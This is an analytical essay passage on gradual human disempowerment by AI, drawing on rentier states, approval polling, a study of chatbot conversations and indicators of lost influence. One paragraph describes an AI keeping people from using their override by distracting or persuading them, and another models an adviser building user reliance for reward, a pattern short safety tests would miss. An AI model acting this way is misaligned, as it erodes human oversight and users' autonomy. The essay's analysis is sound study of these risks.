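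A government also needs people to use force on its behalf. It cannot badly mistreat the groups its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order, as many did in the revolutions of the last century. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a protest before it grew. The government would still depend on the engineers who maintained these systems, but a few hundred engineers are much easier to keep loyal than a whole army.

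The legal system also depends on judges to interpret laws and officials to decide how strictly to apply them. This discretion allows favouritism, as in the housing office where applicants with a friend there moved up the list, but it also lets a clerk delay an order that would ruin a family. Australia's Robodebt scheme could pursue so many people because staff no longer had to work through each case. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become too complex for people to use without more AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that people could lose influence as law and AI agents gradually adapt to each other, even if nobody grants AI systems broad legal rights.

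### Better services and less influence

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the housing example, a family might get a flat within a week. The council could still vote to change the rules, but no councillor would know what the change would do without asking the system.

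In absolute disempowerment, people lose the benefits as well. One way this could happen is through competition for things that both people and AI systems need, such as land and energy. Suppose a household has an income of £40,000 and spends £16,000 on housing and energy. Over ten years the economy grows enormously and the household's income rises by half, to £60,000, but the price of housing and energy triples because AI companies want the same land and electricity. The household now pays £48,000 for them and has £12,000 left for everything else, half of what it had before.

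People with real political influence would not put up with this for long and would vote for cheaper electricity or limits on data centres. Relative disempowerment is dangerous mainly because it removes that protection before anyone needs it. The more extreme outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which the state becomes hostile to human involvement or people cannot meet their basic needs, require many further steps and are much more speculative.

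A loss of influence may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, a country's people could lose much of their influence and still be able to regain it.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already fund themselves with money that their people did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Their rulers can buy loyalty instead of collecting taxes, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence of what AI revenue might do.

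In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies on whether natural resources harm a country's politics. He found robust evidence that oil wealth makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and makes civil war more likely in poorer countries.

Other researchers doubt that oil itself is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. A country might have been authoritarian before anyone found oil there, for reasons that also stopped it from developing other industries. Markus Brückner, Antonio Ciccone and Andrea Tesei even found that rising oil income was good for democracy.

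Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. Many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies in the 1970s, so the money began to reach the rulers. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI profits would free a government from depending on its people only if the government collected those profits. If AI companies kept the profits, the companies would become powerful instead.

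Norway shows that resource wealth need not ruin a democracy. When companies found large oil fields there in 1969, all adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years. The state has put most of its oil income into a public fund, limits how much it spends from the fund each year, and still collects high taxes from ordinary workers and shoppers. Norway fits a wider pattern. One analysis of 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

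This is only partly reassuring for countries that are already democratic when AI money arrives. Oil money replaced some of the taxes Norwegians paid, but Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, engineers, soldiers and civil servants.

Even oil-rich dictators have needed workers and soldiers. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah and cut off most of his government's income. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the regime fell. If machines had run the oil fields and guarded the palace, there would have been no workers to strike and no soldiers to stand aside. Oil states are therefore a fairly mild test of what might happen if AI freed rulers from several kinds of dependence on people at once.

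### Why approval would give little warning

Suppose 80 per cent of residents approve of an AI-run housing service in 2030, 2035 and 2040. In 2030 the city still employs 200 housing officers, who could take over if residents turned against the system. By 2035 it has 40, and by 2040 it has none. The poll doesn't detect this loss because it measures whether residents are satisfied, not whether they could do anything if they became dissatisfied.

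Satisfaction might well rise during these years. Salvadorans kept approving of their president while his party removed the means of voting him out. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, reading about AI's benefits raised people's trust in government even as it reduced their sense of control. Under relative disempowerment, services improve because machines have replaced people, so the same change both raises approval and weakens the public's position. Approval would probably fall once people began to lose the benefits too, but by then the government might have little reason to respond.

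*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people may never feel the loss. People judge cultural change by values their culture has given them. If AI-made stories, songs and companions gradually changed those values, people would experience this as wanting different things. The argument applies less well to jobs and votes, because people can recognise when they lose them. It is also hard to test, because a critic could treat any contentment as a sign of manipulation. To test it, researchers would have to follow people with different exposure to AI-made culture over many years and see whether their values diverged.

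In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville described how citizens could lose their freedom while living comfortably. He imagined a government whose power over them was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would provide for their needs, manage their affairs and keep them in permanent childhood. They would still vote, but only to choose their guardian before returning to their private pleasures.

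Tocqueville's citizens were passive because they had lost the habit of running their own affairs, and he hoped that local self-government, free associations and a free press would preserve it. If they had recovered the habit, their government would have had to listen to them, since it still needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. People under an AI-run state might recover the habit and still have little leverage, because the state would depend on them less.

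*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes how an AI system could deliberately bring about a similar state, in which people keep their authority on paper but never use it. A system whose goal was human welfare would have no reason to harm people, but it might have a reason to stop them from overruling it, because an override could interrupt its work. It could distract them, make itself indispensable or persuade them that the override was never worth using. This applies only to a system that is certain of its goal and expects to gain nothing from correction. A system that was unsure whether it had the right goal would have reason to keep the override working.

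### What people hand over to chatbots

Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers describe a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. This potential exists, for example, when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a plot against him, tells a user whether her partner is a bad person, or writes a break-up message that she sends unchanged.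 AI models classified the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
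| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | under 1% |

Conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

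Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. Users could apparently mark the chatbot down for a mistake they had noticed, but not for one they still believed. Harmful patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

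Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how such reliance could grow. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser's suggestions. After each round of advice it changes as follows:

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ)

Here *η* is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.05, a person who starts at zero follows the adviser 15 per cent of the time after one round, 27 per cent after two and 67 per cent after ten. The figure eventually levels off at 75 per cent.

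An adviser that earns a reward whenever the user approves can gain by building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough for the gain to outweigh the effort. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy is to answer the questions if there are fifteen rounds, but to build reliance if there are sixteen. A safety test that used short sessions would miss this. Limiting the adviser's influence would limit the harm, and clearing its memory often enough would remove the incentive. The model has not been checked against real users, but it shows how a system that only gives advice could come to make most of the decisions.

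None of this is yet a loss of control over institutions. Someone can let a chatbot end her relationship and still vote as she pleases, and a government could automate its police even if nobody had ever asked a chatbot for advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that personal reliance on AI could weaken control over institutions. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more of society's important work will reflect values that nobody chose. Testing this would require studying workplaces and ministries, because consumer conversations cannot show what happens there.

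### Could people stop it in time?

Many critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* point out that people would keep their legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who could replace an AI system that did not make them a profit. On this view, AI is more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to take it from everyone.

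Legal powers are worth little if nobody has to respect them, as Venezuela's opposition discovered after winning the legislature in 2015. But the point about owners is a good one, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does not fully explain how rich and well-informed shareholders would all lose control of their property. Whether they lose it may not matter much to everyone else. A few hundred people who controlled the AI workers, the AI police and the revenue would need the public's consent no more than the machines would. The difference is that, at least for a while, the public could still sue those people, bargain with them or vote against their allies.

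Another objection is that AI could strengthen the public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems aligned with their users could represent them in lawmaking they lack the capacity to follow. For example, a tenants' association without time to study a 900-page housing bill in the week before a vote could have its AI system study the bill and draft amendments for every member. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their possible remedies.

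Such delegates would help most while legislators still had a reason to listen to them. They might also be unable to fix problems that come from competition. Suppose ten companies each have a perfectly loyal AI adviser. If nine of them replace their staff with AI, the tenth adviser will correctly tell its owner to do the same or go bankrupt. The workers then lose their bargaining power even though every adviser served its owner well, and some of the owners may have wanted to keep their staff. AI negotiators might help rivals agree on limits or might just bargain harder, and nobody knows which.

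In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out human reactions that would slow the process, such as protest, new political movements and conflict. People who expect AI to take their jobs will not wait quietly for it to happen, and nearly two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or break off suddenly.

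This is probably the most serious weakness in the scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance, because companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. Resistance also works best while the people resisting are still needed. A strike by lorry drivers can stop a country today, but it would achieve little once most lorries drove themselves.

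Critics have also asked for a concrete story in which each step is plausible. In one such story, a democratic country gets three-quarters of its revenue from work. Over fifteen years, AI takes over most office jobs. After large protests, the government taxes AI companies and pays every adult a generous monthly income, and the protests end. By then, only 15 per cent of revenue comes from work, and AI systems do most of the policing, tax collection and legal drafting. A government that fears losing the next election then cuts the payment in districts that voted against it. Residents there have no jobs to strike from and no taxes to withhold. If they march, no police officer has to decide whether to disperse them.

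At every earlier stage, voters could have elected somebody else, but they did not because life was improving and the payment was what they had demanded. The last step is the weakest because courts, rival politicians and voters in other districts might still stop the government. The story shows that a country could get into this position without a conspiracy or a disobedient AI, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

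### Signs that could be measured now

Since approval is a poor guide, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence more directly. Most of the signs below come from their list. The share of tax revenue that comes from work is worth adding because governments already have the data.

| Sign | What would be worrying | Can anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue from work | A steep fall, with AI profits making up the difference | Yes, from tax records |
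| Labour's share of national income | A large and lasting fall | Yes, though economists dispute the trend |
| AI's share of national income | Rapid growth in income that goes to neither workers nor human owners | No, because national accounts do not separate it from other capital |
| Major company decisions and spending by AI without supervision | People approve few of them, or none | No, because few companies record this |
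| Complexity of new laws | Legislators cannot follow them without AI | Partly, from length and readability |
| AI in courts, policing and the armed forces | No person is in a position to refuse an order | Partly, because governments keep much of it secret |
| Effect of votes and protests on policy | Governments stop changing course after losing public support | Only roughly, and over many years |

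No single sign is enough, because Norway's oil revenue would look alarming on its own, and a very long law may just be badly written. It would be worrying if several signs moved together while approval stayed high.

Strikes offer a more direct test. If half the staff of a tax office stop work for a month and collections hardly fall, the government needs them less than it did. After each strike, officials could publish how much of each service continued and how that compares with the previous strike.
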